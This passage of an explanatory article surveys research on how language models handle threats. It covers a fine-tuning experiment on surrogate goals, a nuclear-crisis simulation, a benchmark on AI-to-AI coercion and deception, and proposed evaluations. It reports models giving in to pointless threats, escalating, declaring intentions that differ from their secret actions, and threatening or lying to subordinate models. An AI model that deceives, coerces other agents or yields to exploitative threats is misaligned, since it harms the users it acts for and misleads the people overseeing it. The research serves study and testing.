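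The experiment used old models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Nobody played the threatener, so the experiment shows that an agent can treat two threats alike, but not that a threatener would believe this or switch to the harmless threat.

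The paper also reports two preliminary findings about how models respond to threats without special training. Some models, which it doesn't name, seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest this happens because, in the text models learn from, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work. A model that responds this way would be easy to exploit, since a threatener wouldn't need to find something the model's user cared about.

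A model that always or never gives in treats every threat alike, which would have made the main test meaningless. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore weak or implausible threats and always yield to highly effective ones. The rates at which the models gave in partly reflect those instructions.

The closest evidence on newer models comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. Their options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

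These models were trying to win a contest between superpowers, in scenarios where backing down could mean losing allies or their regime. Advising someone whether to pay 1,000 dollars is a very different task. The results also depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 per cent with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its games without a deadline and 33 per cent with one. A model that seems unwilling to yield in one setting may therefore yield more readily in another.

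Another recent benchmark, Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, tests whether models make threats. It put models in charge of a subordinate model that refused to do a task. Anthropic's models neither escalated to threats nor lied about the result, and there was a clear split between developers. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models give in to threats, and a model that doesn't make them could still do so.

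Tests of how newer models handle surrogate goals are at an early stage. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, describes a way to identify models that endorse commitments that would later rule out safe Pareto improvements. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to more realistic negotiations, including Payne's nuclear crises.
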